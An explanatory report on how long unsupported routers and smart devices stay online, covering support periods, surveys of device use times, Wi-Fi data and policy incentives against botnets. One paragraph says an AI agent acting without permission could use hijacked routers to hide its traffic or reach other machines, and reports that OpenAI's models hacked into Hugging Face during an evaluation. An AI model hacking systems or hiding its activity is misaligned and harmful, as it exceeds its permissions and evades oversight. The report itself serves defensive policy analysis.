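# How Long End-of-Life Routers and Smart Devices Stay Online, and How Fast Hardening Incentives Could Replace Them

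## What end-of-life devices are and why their replacement rate matters

An end-of-life device is a connected device, such as a home router or network camera, that no longer gets security fixes from its maker. The date the fixes stop is the device's end of life (EoL), which some makers call end of support. The device usually still works after that date, and owners often keep using it for years. Criminals and state-backed hackers look for these devices, take them over and combine them into botnets, which are groups of compromised devices that one operator controls.

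A hardening incentive is a rule, payment or liability that gives makers, owners or internet providers a reason to secure or remove weak devices. Many act on new purchases or on an owner's decision to unplug a device, so their effect on all devices in use depends on how fast people replace old ones. That speed matters more now that people propose these incentives as protection against advanced AI, because there may be little time to replace devices.

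### Why a device outlives its fixes

A router forwards packets, the small units in which data travel, between a home or office network and the internet. The FCC, the US telecommunications regulator, uses a definition in *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Extension and Expansion of Waiver* (2026) that covers consumer-grade networking devices meant mainly for homes, which customers can install themselves. A router for a small office or home office is also called a SOHO router. A network camera contains a small computer that sends its pictures over the network, so the owner can watch a porch or a stockroom from a phone.

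Routers and smart devices both run on firmware, the built-in software that controls a device's hardware. Firmware contains a lot of code, including an operating system, the settings page where the owner logs in, and the part that handles Wi-Fi. Some of that code contains mistakes, and some of those mistakes let an outsider take control of the device. When the manufacturer learns of a mistake, it can write a corrected version, which the device downloads automatically or the owner installs manually.

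After a maker stops updating a device, the firmware stays the same, but other people learn more about its code over the following years. In October 2026 the security researcher Quentin Kaiser described a router flaw at a conference in Paris. According to TechSpot's *Millions of routers can be hijacked over Wi-Fi* (2026), the bug was 16 years old. A router can have a flaw like that for its whole working life and still forward packets normally. If the maker still supports the model when someone finds the flaw, owners can expect an update. Otherwise, the router stays vulnerable for as long as it is plugged in.

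Hui Jun Tay, who led a study of vulnerable routers and cameras, says in Arizona State University's *Researchers race against routers and hackers* (2026) that owners may not know a device has expired: "There isn't like a giant warning label that flashes up."

### One model from release to disposal

The RV320 and RV325, two small-business routers from the US network equipment maker Cisco, have an unusually well-documented history. Most of the dates below come from Cisco's end-of-life notice (2019). The release date is less certain because it comes from a reseller's page, *Cisco RV RV325-K9-NA EOL Dates*, which puts several later milestones about a year earlier than Cisco does.

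| Date | Event | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 8 October 2013 | Release of the RV325 | Cisco |
| 31 October 2019 | Announcement of end of sale and end of life | Cisco |
| 30 January 2020 | Last day to order | Cisco |
| 29 January 2021 | Last date for new firmware | Cisco |
| 5 April 2023 | Publication of a serious new flaw | Whoever finds it, and Cisco |
| 31 January 2025 | Last service under existing contracts | Cisco |
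| No fixed date | Resale to another user | The owner and a dealer |
| No fixed date | Unplugging and recycling | The last owner |

Cisco stopped maintaining the router's firmware on 29 January 2021, the date that matters for security. That date is easy to miss between the "End-of-Life Announcement" 15 months earlier and the "Last Date of Support" four years later. A business could therefore have held a valid service contract in 2024 for a router whose firmware Cisco no longer maintained.

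The length of the support period, during which the maker supplies security updates, also depends on whether it is counted from the product's release or the buyer's purchase. Cisco maintained the RV325 for a little over seven years, if the reseller's release date is right, but someone who ordered one on the last possible day got updates for one day less than a year.

GCVE's *CVE-2023-20118* (2023), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes a flaw in the settings page of the RV320, the RV325 and four older models. Anyone who already has the administrator's login can use it to take full control of the router. The entry marks the flaw as listed in the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use. In an advisory on vulnerabilities in the RV320 and RV325, Cisco wrote that it "has not released and will not release software updates" to address them.

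An owner who followed Cisco's advice in January 2021 would have replaced their device with an RV340 or RV345. Cisco stopped selling that series nine months later, on 28 October 2021. A replacement device comes with a new support period, but some years of that period may already have passed when the owner buys it.

The old router may be resold instead of recycled. Curvature, a dealer in used network hardware, says in its *End of Sale Announcements* that a maker's end-of-sale and end-of-support dates are closely tied to when pre-owned purchases become a better fit. Second-hand sales of a model can therefore pick up just as its maker stops issuing fixes. Use time, meaning how long a device is kept running, has to include the time with every owner. Cisco offers to take back and recycle old equipment from business users, but the owner has to decide to send it in.

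Governments can change some of these dates. In March 2026 the FCC added foreign-made routers, except those with a special approval, to its list of equipment that can no longer be authorised for the US market. Under its existing rules, this would also have barred firmware changes, including security updates, to models it had already authorised. The FCC waived that bar, and in May it extended the waiver until at least 1 January 2029. The waiver allows manufacturers to issue updates but does not require them to.

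Another US agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), has acted on the last row of the table by ordering federal civilian agencies to remove unsupported "edge devices", the routers, firewalls and similar machines at the boundary of a network. According to Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices*, agencies have three months to list these devices and a year to replace those already past their end of support. The order does not apply to households or private firms.

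### Four groups that are easy to confuse

The installed base is all devices of a kind now in use, whatever year they were sold. Some of these devices are unsupported, some have a known vulnerability, and some are exposed to the internet. These groups overlap, but a device can be in one without being in the others, so the size of one group is a poor estimate of the size of another.

A device is unsupported once its EoL date has passed. CISA's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), a fact sheet written with the FBI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that the manufacturer no longer monitors such a product for defects or patches it. A router one week past its EoL date, running the last firmware, may have no publicly described flaw, but it has no prospect of a fix when one is found.

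A known vulnerability is a publicly described flaw, whether or not a fix exists. (A flaw that the maker does not yet know of is a zero-day.) Many supported devices have known vulnerabilities because their owners have not installed the maker's updates. *Analyzing The Mirai IoT Botnet and Its Recent Variants* (2025), a study of malware that attacks routers and cameras, notes that Hikvision, a large maker of surveillance cameras, warned its users about a flaw, yet cameras that have not been updated remain open to attack. Unpatched supported devices may even be the larger part of the problem. Geller (2026), in *Hackers seize on vulnerable IoT devices to spy, pivot and route traffic*, reported a finding that known vulnerabilities with available patches are by far the biggest risk to connected devices. If that is right, removing every unsupported device would still leave many vulnerable ones in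 place.

Official lists of affected models can also omit vulnerable ones. Tay's team at Arizona State University tried dozens of publicly known attacks on 3,569 firmware versions from 566 router and camera models. They found 422 combinations of device and attack that nobody had reported before, and estimated that more than a million devices now online may be vulnerable even with the newest firmware their makers offer. A large portion of the vulnerable devices had reached end of life. The team extrapolated the million figure from firmware tests without checking people's routers, but it suggests that owners should not be too reassured if their model is missing from the maker's list.

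An exposed device responds to connections from the public internet, so scans can find it. Most home cameras sit behind a router that blocks unsolicited incoming connections, so a scan from outside will not find them. The router itself faces the internet directly, but its settings page can normally be reached only from the home network unless someone has turned on remote administration. Devices that are not exposed can still be attacked. The Wi-Fi flaw that Kaiser described, for example, concerns attackers within radio range, and an internet scan would not detect them. An old, flawed camera on a closed network is therefore unsupported and vulnerable but not exposed, while a new router with remote administration turned on is exposed but may be supported and free of flaws.

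Researchers measure these conditions separately. In the first study of its kind, *A Measurement Study on the (In)security of End-of-Life (EoL) Embedded Devices* (2021), Wang and colleagues analyzed whether EoL devices were still alive separately from their vulnerabilities. *Am I Infected?* (2025) reports on a service, with a questionnaire in Japanese, that lets people test their own connection. The service counts "End of support" as one risk and Telnet, an outdated remote-login protocol, as another, and a single user can have both. The devices it could identify included 42 unsupported models with sale years from 2007 to 2016: 23 storage devices, 14 routers and 5 web cameras. Users dealt with unsupported devices at a high rate and with the Telnet problem at a low rate. These users had chosen to run a security test, so the high rate is weak evidence about owners in general.

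### What a hijacked router is good for

A home router is valuable to an intruder, despite its weak processor and little memory, because it is always on, it has an ordinary household internet address, and hardly anyone checks it.

The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Proxy Services Exploiting End of Life Routers* (2025) warns that criminals use hijacked routers as proxies, which relay other people's traffic and hide its origin. When a criminal visits a website through a hijacked router, the site records the router's address instead of the criminal's, and an investigator who traces that address finds a household that knows nothing about it. Demand for such connections continues. In October 2026, Fadilpašić's *D-Link, Ubiquiti devices hijacked by hackers to plunder stolen bandwidth* described intruders who put legitimate software on other people's devices to use their internet connections.

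A compromised router can also scan for other vulnerable routers. The FBI gives the example of TheMoon, malware that researchers first found on routers in 2014. An infected router contacts the operator's server for instructions, which may include searching for more vulnerable routers, so the network grows with little further effort. Eleven years after that first discovery, the FBI warned of a new variant, which suggests how long old routers can sustain one family of malware.

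The third common use is flooding, in which thousands of devices send traffic to one website or service until it can no longer respond to real visitors. One router contributes almost nothing to this, so operators need many of them. CISA also warns that state-backed intruders use unsupported devices at the edge of office networks to get into the modern, well-maintained systems behind them.

All of this would be as useful to an AI agent acting without permission as it is to a criminal. A home router is far too small to run a large AI model, but an agent could use one to hide where its traffic comes from or to reach other machines. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a repository of AI technology, during an evaluation (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). That attack targeted a company, not home equipment.

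In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, asked what regulation he would support if AI risk were high and the critical period were perhaps five years away. One of his suggestions was to hold the owners or operators of any equipment liable if an AI takes it over in the course of a catastrophic act. He singled out computing and biological infrastructure, but the proposal would also cover home routers. He hoped this broad incentive would make the world's infrastructure as secure as possible. The five-year premise raises the question of how much of the world's equipment would be resold or recycled in that time.

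### A stock with an inflow and an outflow

The installed base is all the devices in use. Sales add to it, and retirements reduce it. A device is retired when its owner takes it out of service for good. Resale doesn't count as retirement, because the device only moves to another user. The retirement rate is the share of devices in use that are retired each year. If sales equal retirements, the installed base stays the same size while new devices slowly replace old ones.

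Unsupported devices are a subset of all devices in use. Devices are normally still supported when sold, and they join this group in batches, when the maker's EoL date for their model arrives. They leave it when their owners unplug them. The group therefore grows when makers shorten support periods or owners keep equipment longer, even if sales stay the same.

A rule on new products works slowly because it leaves old devices in place. Even if every new router were perfectly secure from tomorrow, the old ones would stay in use until their owners replaced them. As a rule of thumb, Arizona State University puts the service life of network hardware at six, eight or even ten years. In a steady market, that means between a tenth and a sixth of devices leave each year, so 83 to 90 percent of the old routers would still be running a year after the rule began. A rule that got owners to install updates,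 or an order to remove old equipment, such as CISA's, can work faster if people comply, because it applies to devices already in use.

Average replacement rates may overstate how quickly the risk falls, because the devices that botnet operators want could be the ones owners have forgotten, and these may stay online longer than the rest. A new rule also has a lead time, the delay between its proposal and the first day it changes what people buy, update or unplug. During that delay, the old turnover continues. To estimate how many years would pass between the proposal of a new incentive and a real fall in the number of devices an attacker can use, we first need to know how long people keep their routers and cameras.

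## How long routers and smart devices stay in use

Nobody keeps a register of when each router goes out of service, so estimates of how long routers stay in use rely on indirect evidence. In surveys, owners report when they got their devices and how long they plan to keep them. Network tests show how quickly new Wi-Fi technology replaces older versions. Both kinds of evidence are distorted in ways that affect the estimates, so the figures below are accompanied by corrections.

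### What owners in five EU countries reported

Kustosch, Gañán and colleagues (2025), in *Regulating Smart Device Support Periods*, surveyed 993 people in France, Germany, Poland, Spain and the Netherlands. Participants listed the kinds of smart device they used and answered detailed questions about up to three of them, picked at random, which yielded data on 2,753 devices in use. For devices that owners had acquired new, the team added the years of use so far to the years of use still planned. For example, a router that has been in use for four years and that its owner plans to keep for three more counts as seven years.

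Many early participants misunderstood the question and gave the year they first owned any smartphone instead of their current one. The team reworded the questions and asked the 579 people who had already taken part to answer again, and 552 did.

Total use times for phones and smartwatches were mostly two to four years. Smart TVs, lighting and thermostats lasted much longer, and many owners reported more than ten years of total use for most kinds of device other than phones and watches. The team published these use times as a chart of distributions, without an average for routers. Another part of the survey gives a more precise router figure. Participants read a short description of a device, imagined buying it today and predicted how many years it would last, regardless of who owned it.

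| Device | Participants who use one | Share of them who don't know the brand | Predicted lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartwatch | 503 | 5% | 5.0 years |
| Robot vacuum cleaner | 264 | 11% | 5.6 years |
| Smart speaker | 281 | 4% | 6.4 years |
| Security camera | 192 | 27% | 6.8 years |
| Home router | 611 | 37% | 6.9 years |
| Connected printer | 582 | 7% | 7.0 years |
| Smart washing machine | 108 | 9% | 7.9 years |
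| Smart thermostat | 111 | 34% | 9.2 years |

The lifetimes in the table come from the team's statistical model, which gives a reference value for a smart speaker and percentage differences from it for the other devices. They are approximate, because predictions also varied by country, and owners of a device expected it to last 8 percent longer than non-owners did. The differences between speaker, camera and router are not statistically significant. About seven years is a fair summary for a router. That is longer than the five years of updates that a new EU law will normally require, and near the top of the one to eight years that *Missing, Present and Conflicting* (Vetrivel, van Eeten and Gañán, 2026) found on product pages in European online shops.

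Only 611 of the 993 participants listed a router, although all of them were answering an online survey. Some of the others may have had only a mobile connection, but some probably had a router and didn't think of it as a device they use. More than a third of those who listed a router couldn't name its brand, which an owner needs to look up the EoL date.

### Why the end of updates seldom ends use

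Kustosch and colleagues also asked participants why they had recently stopped using 398 devices. Wanting a newer device accounted for 20 percent of the reasons they gave, flaws in the old one for 19 percent, and complete failure for 12 percent. The end of updates accounted for 5 percent and security concerns for 3 percent. Participants who planned to give up a device within a year gave similar reasons, with 62 mentioning faults and 14 mentioning the end of updates.

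Ignorance only partly explains why people keep unsupported devices. About 70 percent of participants expected that a device would get no more security fixes once its support ended, yet only 12 percent said they respond to security risks by giving up devices at that point. Owners can't see the effect of a missing update, but they notice when a router drops the connection during a video call. Consumer Reports' *Hey Siri, Are You a Zombie?* describes a survey of 2,130 Americans in which 43 percent of people with a connected device hadn't known, when they last bought one, that it might lose software support. Among owners who knew that a device had lost support, 39 percent had learned it from the manufacturer.

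Longer support could lead people to keep their devices longer. In the European survey, 78 percent agreed that they would use their devices for longer if security updates continued. Kustosch and colleagues doubt that such answers predict behaviour, with good reason, since few people stop using a device when its updates end. But if the answers are even partly right, a rule that adds two years of updates would shorten the unsupported period by less than two years.

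Participants still had 48 percent of the devices they had stopped using at home. They had given away 14 percent and sold 12 percent, so about a quarter went to someone else, who may have plugged them in again. Among devices in use, 9 percent were second-hand, ranging from 5 percent in Spain to 14 percent in France. The team left second-hand devices out of its use times because it couldn't know how long the previous owner had kept them.

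### How surveys of devices in use distort lifespans

Long-lived devices are over-represented in any survey of what people have now. Suppose shops sell equal numbers of two routers every year, one that lasts two years and one that lasts ten. The routers sold last six years on average. But on any given day, homes contain two years' worth of sales of the short-lived router and ten years' worth of the long-lived one, so five out of six routers in use are long-lived. If a surveyor could know the full lifespan of every router in use, the average would be 8.7 years.

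In general, if use times have a mean of *m* and a standard deviation of *s*, and sales are steady, the mean full lifespan of the devices in use is

*m* + *s*²/*m*

In the example, *m* is 6 and *s* is 4, which gives 6 + 16/6, or about 8.7. The error grows as lifespans vary more.

Asking only how old a device is now underestimates how long it will be used, because all the devices surveyed are still in use. In the same example, their average age when surveyed would be half of 8.7 years, or about 4.3 years. Kustosch and colleagues addressed this by adding the time people planned to keep using each device, but those plans are guesses, and the sample still contains too many long-lived devices.

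Devices that people have already given up have a known lifespan, but for new kinds of product these are mostly the ones that lasted a short time. Few homes had a smart speaker ten years ago, for example, so few speakers could have been used for that long. Phones, smartwatches and robot vacuums also made up 219 of the 398 devices given up, which leaves little information about routers.

The European figures are probably too low because of who took part. The team recruited through Prolific, an online panel whose members tend to be younger and more comfortable with technology than the public, and only 154 of the 993 participants were 55 or older. People who have not touched their router since an engineer installed it years ago are unlikely to answer surveys on Prolific.

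### Router ages in Britain and the United States

A survey for the price comparison site MoneySuperMarket found that 16 percent of broadband customers in Britain have a router more than five years old (Gammell, 2025, *Over 4.5m broadband customers exposed to security risks*). *Millions of people in the UK at risk of using unsecure routers* (Which?, 2021) gave an earlier estimate that up to 2.4 million adults had not had a new router in five years. The two figures can't show a trend, because one counts households and the other counts adults.

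If sales are steady, the 16 percent figure limits average use time to just under six years. Suppose every router lasted exactly *L* years. Their ages would then be spread evenly between zero and *L*, and the share older than five years would be (*L* − 5)/*L*, which equals 0.16 when *L* is 5/0.84, or about 5.95 years. Any mixture of short and long lifespans that gives the same 16 percent has a lower average. For example, if people retired routers at a constant rate regardless of age, the average would be under three years.

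Six years is the low end of the six to ten years that Arizona State University gives as a rule of thumb. The survey figure may be too low. People who don't know the brand of their router may not know its age either, and if many households have recently changed to a faster connection, the routers now in use will be younger than usual. A router that a provider takes back and sends to another customer would also look new to that customer. Still, the British figure is a measurement, and the university offers no data to support its rule of thumb.

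Consumer Reports' *American Experiences Survey* (2025) asked a nationally representative sample of 2,016 American adults whether they had bought a router in the past 24 months. Thirty-four percent had bought a standard router, and 18 percent had bought a mesh system, which uses several units to spread Wi-Fi through a home. Some had bought both, so 802 people, or about 40 percent, had bought at least one. That is about 20 percent a year, which would put the average gap between purchases at five years. The real gap could be longer, because some purchases were additions or first routers and people often remember a purchase as more recent than it was. But the question also excluded routers that people rent from their internet provider, and accounting for those would make the gap shorter.

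Of the American buyers, 48 percent had bought the router directly from their internet provider. In Britain, Gammell notes, most people get one from the provider when they sign up. Provider-supplied routers have a natural replacement date, because a new contract often comes with new equipment. A router bought independently has no such date and usually stays in use until someone becomes frustrated with it. The difference may be smaller in practice. ISPreview's *Study Claims UK Consumers Want Universal Broadband Routers* (2022) points out that most customers don't change provider very often, and Which? complained that providers leave existing customers with old, unsupported equipment. None of these surveys reports use times for the two groups separately.

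### Wi-Fi generations as a second clock

Wi-Fi comes in numbered generations, and a router's hardware limits which ones it can use. Wi-Fi 4 dates from 2009, and the first Wi-Fi 7 routers went on sale in 2023. Ookla, which makes the Speedtest app, records which generation is in use when Android users test their connections. Each generation's share gives a rough idea of how quickly old routers disappear, without relying on anyone's memory.

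In the first quarter of 2026, Wi-Fi 4 accounted for 33.2 percent of tests worldwide, Wi-Fi 5 for 38.3 percent, Wi-Fi 6 for 26.7 percent and Wi-Fi 7 for 1.8 percent, according to TelecomLead's *Wi-Fi 7 Investments Accelerate as Wi-Fi 6 Gains Market Share*. Four years earlier, Wi-Fi 6 accounted for 6 percent and Wi-Fi 7 was not yet on sale, so older generations made up about 94 percent.

| Region | Wi-Fi 5 and older, early 2022 | Wi-Fi 5 and older, early 2026 | Average fall per year, relative to the year before |
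|---|---|---|---|
| World | 94% | 71.5% | 6.6% |
| North America | 79.1% | 35.7% | 18% |

Worldwide, older Wi-Fi generations lost 5.6 percentage points a year. The pace varies widely between countries. Wi-Fi 6 and 7 together accounted for 58.7 percent of tests in Switzerland but 30.7 percent in Ireland. In Africa, Wi-Fi 4 alone still accounted for 48.8 percent, according to tech.africa's *Africa still runs on Wi-Fi 4 and 2.4 GHz, Ookla finds*.

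Some Wi-Fi 4 connections run through Wi-Fi 5 routers, so the headline of TechRadar's *Millions at risk* is wrong to suggest that a third of the world's routers date from the Wi-Fi 4 era. Most home routers broadcast at both 2.4 GHz and 5 GHz. Wi-Fi 5 works only at 5 GHz, so a Wi-Fi 5 router uses Wi-Fi 4 at 2.4 GHz, and a phone on that band counts as a Wi-Fi 4 connection. The error could be large, since 38.5 percent of all tests ran at 2.4 GHz. The table avoids this error by adding Wi-Fi 4 and Wi-Fi 5 together.

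The table also doesn't correct for the age of the phone. A connection uses the newest Wi-Fi generation that both phone and router support, so an old phone makes a new router look old. Computer Weekly's *Wi-Fi 7 gains ground but advanced Wi-Fi standards lag in Europe* reports that 61.4 percent of the Android tests came from phones that support Wi-Fi 6 or newer. The Wi-Fi 6 and 7 connections, 28.5 percent of tests, must all have come from those phones. Among people with those phones, about 46 percent therefore had a newer router (28.5/61.4). If people with older phones are less likely to have a new router, the true worldwide share is between 28.5 and 46 percent. Part of the decline since 2022 also reflects people who bought a new phone and kept the same router.

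Wi-Fi generation isn't a reliable measure of a router's age, either. Shops keep selling Wi-Fi 5 routers after Wi-Fi 6 appears, and an owner who replaces a broken Wi-Fi 5 router with a new one of the same generation retires a device without changing Ookla's shares. The worldwide fall of 6.6 percent a year is therefore not a retirement rate. If it were, routers would stay in use for an average of 15 years, which no survey supports.

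#### What Omdia's forecast implies about retirement

The research firm Omdia estimates the installed base of consumer broadband equipment, so phones don't distort its figures. It expects Wi-Fi 7 to grow from 3.6 percent of that equipment worldwide in 2025 to 13.8 percent in 2030, and Wi-Fi 6 to reach 62 percent by then. That would leave at most 24 percent on Wi-Fi 5 or older.

TelecomLead also gives Omdia's growth rates, which make it possible to work out a retirement rate. Wi-Fi 7's share would rise by 30.8 percent a year, but Omdia puts its growth at 35.2 percent. The two figures fit together if the growth rate counts devices and the whole installed base grows by about 3.3 percent a year. Wi-Fi 6 grows by 9.7 percent a year on the same measure, so its 62 percent in 2030 implies about 46 percent in 2025. That leaves roughly 50 percent for the older generations in 2025. (The other half, with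 Wi-Fi 6 or 7, is close to the 46 percent from the phone correction above, which is some reassurance that both calculations are sound.)

The number of older-generation routers has to fall by about 11 percent a year for their share of a growing total to shrink from 50 to 24 percent. If nobody bought another Wi-Fi 5 router, that would be their retirement rate, and a constant rate of 11 percent means an average use time of about nine years. People still buy some, so the actual retirement rate must be higher and use times shorter. Any Wi-Fi 8 routers in use by 2030 would also shorten the estimate. But old routers probably leave service faster than new ones, so their retirement rate may exceed the average for all routers. Nine years is a reasonable upper figure for the worldwide average, though it rests on a forecast.

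### Cameras, recorders and business equipment

There is much less evidence about cameras. The European survey's prediction of 6.8 years is almost the same as for routers, and Arizona State University's range of six to ten years covers both. Its researchers say people keep routers and cameras longer than phones, which they replace every few years, and suggest replacing network devices every four to five years. A camera may well outlast the router it connects to, because no provider offers a new camera with each contract and a faster broadband line doesn't make it obsolete. None of the surveys covers video recorders, which store footage from several cameras, so any figure for them is a guess.

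Business equipment can stay in use much longer. For *Security by Expectation*, Kustosch (2026) interviewed hospital staff about networked medical devices. The medical technicians considered 10 to 15 years a normal lifespan, which their colleagues in IT thought long. Hospital equipment costs far more than a router, so this is weak evidence of how long a shop or a dentist's office keeps its equipment. But even with a seven-year use time, a firm that bought one of the last Cisco RV325s in January 2020 would still be using it in January 2027, six years after its EoL date.

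### What speeds up or delays replacement

Faster broadband is the clearest cause of early replacement. In Singapore, the government has pushed households towards 10-gigabit-per-second connections and told them that their Wi-Fi 6 routers can't reach that speed. Providers there include Wi-Fi 7 routers in their fastest packages. Wi-Fi 7 accounted for 25.1 percent of tests in Singapore in early 2026, compared with 1.8 percent worldwide.

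Providers can change a country's routers quickly when they decide to. MobileSyrup reports that Canada's Wi-Fi 7 share rose from 0.6 to 4.9 percent in the year after Rogers, Bell and Telus began supplying the hardware. Whether providers decide to do this depends partly on how they compete. ISPreview's *UK Shows Strong Adoption of Latest Wi-Fi 6 and 7 Standards* (2026) describes a "box war" among French providers over who supplies the best router, while Italian providers compete on price. The 6 GHz band, which only recent routers can use, accounted for 8.6 percent of tests in France and 0.4 percent in Italy. Use of the band is also low in Spain despite its extensive fibre, and providers there also compete on price.

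Customers tend not to replace their routers without a push from a provider. CircleID's *Wi-Fi 7 Adoption Is Accelerating* notes that broadband customers keep their routers unless they change provider. Breakage eventually makes replacement necessary, but device failure made up only 12 percent of the reasons for replacement in the European survey, and routers have no battery to wear out.

Retail shipments of Wi-Fi routers were 6 percent lower in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and almost 34 percent below their 2021 peak, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint reported in Tom's Hardware's *Global consumer Wi-Fi router shipments fell 6% in Q1 2026*. Many households upgraded during the pandemic and see no reason to do so again. Internet providers also supply better routers than they used to, and these replace old routers too, so the fall in retail shipments is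 weak evidence that people are keeping routers for longer.

Higher memory prices could keep routers in use longer. Demand from AI data centres has raised the cost of memory and processors, and Computer Weekly reports that this has increased costs for router makers as well as phone makers. A more expensive router gives an owner a reason to keep the old one another year. A provider that ships hundreds of thousands of routers has a stronger reason to leave working equipment in place.

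Nobody has yet measured how much this delays replacement. Suppose routers last seven years on average, so that about 14.3 percent leave service each year. If higher prices cut all replacements by a sustained 6 percent, the rate would drop to 13.4 percent and the average use time would rise to nearly seven and a half years. That change is small compared with the uncertainty about the average. A severe shortage could delay replacement further, especially if providers postponed whole replacement programmes.

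### A range for average use time

For home routers, an average use time of five to nine years is defensible, with seven as the central figure. Purchases in the United States suggest about five years, and router ages in Britain suggest less than six. Europeans predict about seven. The worldwide figure calculated from Omdia's forecast is up to about nine years, but it includes poorer countries, where equipment is probably replaced more slowly. In a steady market, 20 percent of routers leave service each year if the average use time is five years, 14 percent if it is seven, and 11 percent if it is nine.

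This range is a judgement and has no statistical confidence level. Nobody has followed a large sample of routers from purchase to disposal, including resale, and such a study could move the central figure by a year or two in either direction. Individual countries may well fall outside the range. Britain's figure could be four years if its survey is accurate and lifespans there vary a lot. This report uses the same range for cameras, although the evidence for them is thinner. An average above nine years for business equipment would not be surprising.

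The spread around the average is even less certain. If every router lasted exactly seven years, none would be running after ten, but about a fifth would still be running if one in seven left service each year regardless of age. In the British survey, only 16 percent of routers were over five years old, which suggests a smaller group of very old routers in that country, but people who have forgotten their router are also the least likely to report its age correctly.

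## When updates end, and why available updates go uninstalled

A router that stays in use for seven years can spend much of that time with a known flaw. Either its maker has not written a fix, or the fix exists and nobody has installed it. Better updating can help only when a fix exists.

### How long makers promise to write fixes

Cameras have some of the shortest published support periods. In their study of European online shops, Vetrivel and colleagues collected the periods listed by two large Dutch retailers, bol.com and Coolblue. Both retailers most often listed 12 or 24 months for cameras. Price made no difference on bol.com, and on Coolblue the more expensive cameras had slightly shorter periods.

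Both shops count the update period from the model's introduction, so someone who buys a camera with a 24-month promise one year after its introduction has one year of promised updates left. If the camera runs for 6.8 years after purchase, as Europeans predict, it will have no promise of fixes for 85 percent of that time.

The true figure is probably lower, because shops tend to understate how long devices are supported. For 15 cameras, the team found a support period on both Coolblue and the manufacturer's website. The two periods matched for only three cameras, and for 11 of the other 12 the manufacturer promised longer support. When the researchers, posing as customers, asked Coolblue where its figures came from, it cited "internal case studies" that it could not share.

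The Dutch figures don't cover routers, but some router makers publish end dates. ASUS's *[Networking Product] Duration of Security Update Support (only for UK)* promises four years of updates, until 31 December 2025, for a group of products including several ZenWiFi home routers. TP-Link's *Duration of Security Support* promises updates for the Archer GE800 until 31 October 2026. That router uses Wi-Fi 7, and the first Wi-Fi 7 routers went on sale in 2023, so the promise covered less than four years.

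Both makers add that they may continue support for longer, and some makers do. According to BGR's *5 Wi-Fi Router Brands With The Longest Software Support*, ASUS supports its routers for most of a decade, while other makers quietly stop after a couple of years. Cisco's support for the RV325, which lasted about seven years, was therefore fairly generous. The number of vulnerable routers depends on whether makers keep issuing updates after the promised period, although buyers can rely only on the promise.

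Device makers stop issuing updates partly because of cost. A device's firmware includes software from the company that made its main chip. Consumer Reports' *Longevity By Design* explains that chip companies generally issue updates every 12 to 18 months, for about two or three years of a product's life. After that, the device maker often has to pay for them. Limited memory can also prevent updates. New firmware is usually larger than the version it replaces, so a device with just enough memory for its original software may have no room for later fixes.

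### How hard it is to find the end date

In September and October 2024, staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, looked up 184 smart products from 64 categories, including routers and security cameras. The FTC's *Smart Device Makers' Failure to Provide Updates May Leave You Smarting* (2024) reports that 163 of the product pages, or 89 percent, gave no support period or end date.

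Staff spent at most three minutes on each page and didn't open linked manuals. They then searched Google for up to three minutes and found the information for another 43 products, often elsewhere on the manufacturer's site. They found no answer for the remaining 120 products, 65 percent of the total. Some of the answers were misleading. Two product pages promised "lifetime" support, but another page on the same manufacturer's site gave an end date of 2028 for one product and showed that security updates for the other had stopped in 2021.

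Amazon's European sites have a field for the date when updates end, but sellers rarely fill it in. Vetrivel and colleagues found a date on only 51 listings for cameras, printers, speakers and watches, or 0.3 percent, and 18 of those dates had already passed. On bol.com, 62 percent of camera listings gave a support period. The Dutch consumer regulator has required large online shops to provide this information since 2020, which probably explains the difference. Britain has imposed a similar duty on manufacturers since April 2024, but it had little visible effect, as only 0.4 percent of camera listings on Amazon's British site gave a date.

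### When a maker drops a product

A camera that depends on its maker's servers may stop working when the maker shuts them down. It can also fail gradually, as new versions of a phone's operating system break the app that controls it. Either failure gives the owner a reason to unplug the camera. A router doesn't need its maker's servers to forward packets, so it can keep working long after the maker has stopped supporting it or gone out of business.

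D-Link, a Taiwanese maker of network equipment, ended support for four router models on 1 May 2024. That November, after a researcher found a critical flaw in them, the company told owners to stop using them and said it did not plan to fix the flaw, according to Consumer Reports' *The Hidden Lifespan of Smart Devices*. This advice could help only owners who heard it and knew which model they had.

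Some owners can install OpenWrt, free replacement firmware that a community of developers maintains. It provides fixes for some old routers after their makers stop. But it doesn't run on every model, and people who can't name the brand of their router are unlikely to install it.

### Abandoned companion apps

Makers also abandon the phone apps that many smart devices come with for setup and control. In *When Apps Outlive Vendors*, Kang, Thomas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to read the descriptions of 4.07 million Android apps from a research archive and pick out the 95,058 that seemed to control smart devices. By March 2025, 54,886 of these had disappeared from Google's app store, and another 6,614 had gone two years without an update. The team counted all 61,500 as abandoned, about 65 percent of the apps it had identified.

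The researchers then converted each app back into readable code. They checked its software libraries against a public vulnerability database, tested whether the web addresses in it still worked, and traced where it sent data. For comparison, they ran the same tests on 500 of the most-installed companion apps that still received updates.

| Finding | Abandoned apps | Maintained apps |
|---|---|---|
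| Has a library that matches a known vulnerability | 73.6% | 69.8% |
| Contains at least one dead web address | 100% | 88.8% |
| Contains at least one address on a blocklist | 69.4% | 11.4% |
| Uses outdated encryption | 8.4% | 17% |
| Share of data destinations that are dead, blocklisted or under new ownership | 40.8% | 0.4% |

The 73.6 percent figure is weak evidence about abandonment, because the figure for maintained apps is almost as high. It is also unreliable, since 52.5 percent of the matches in a hand-checked sample were wrong. The blocklist figure is less alarming than it seems, because about two thirds of the matching addresses belonged to advertising networks. Only 5 percent of the abandoned apps contained an address listed as malicious.

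The last row of the table matters most because when a company lets a web address expire, anyone can register it and receive whatever the app still sends there. The team could trace the ownership of only about 250 addresses. Roughly 14 had changed hands, and 2,154 apps still contained one of those 14. The team found 1,444 abandoned apps, or 2.3 percent, that send data to a risky address. The contrast with maintained apps is probably exaggerated, because the comparison group came from the most popular apps, whose makers can afford to look after them.

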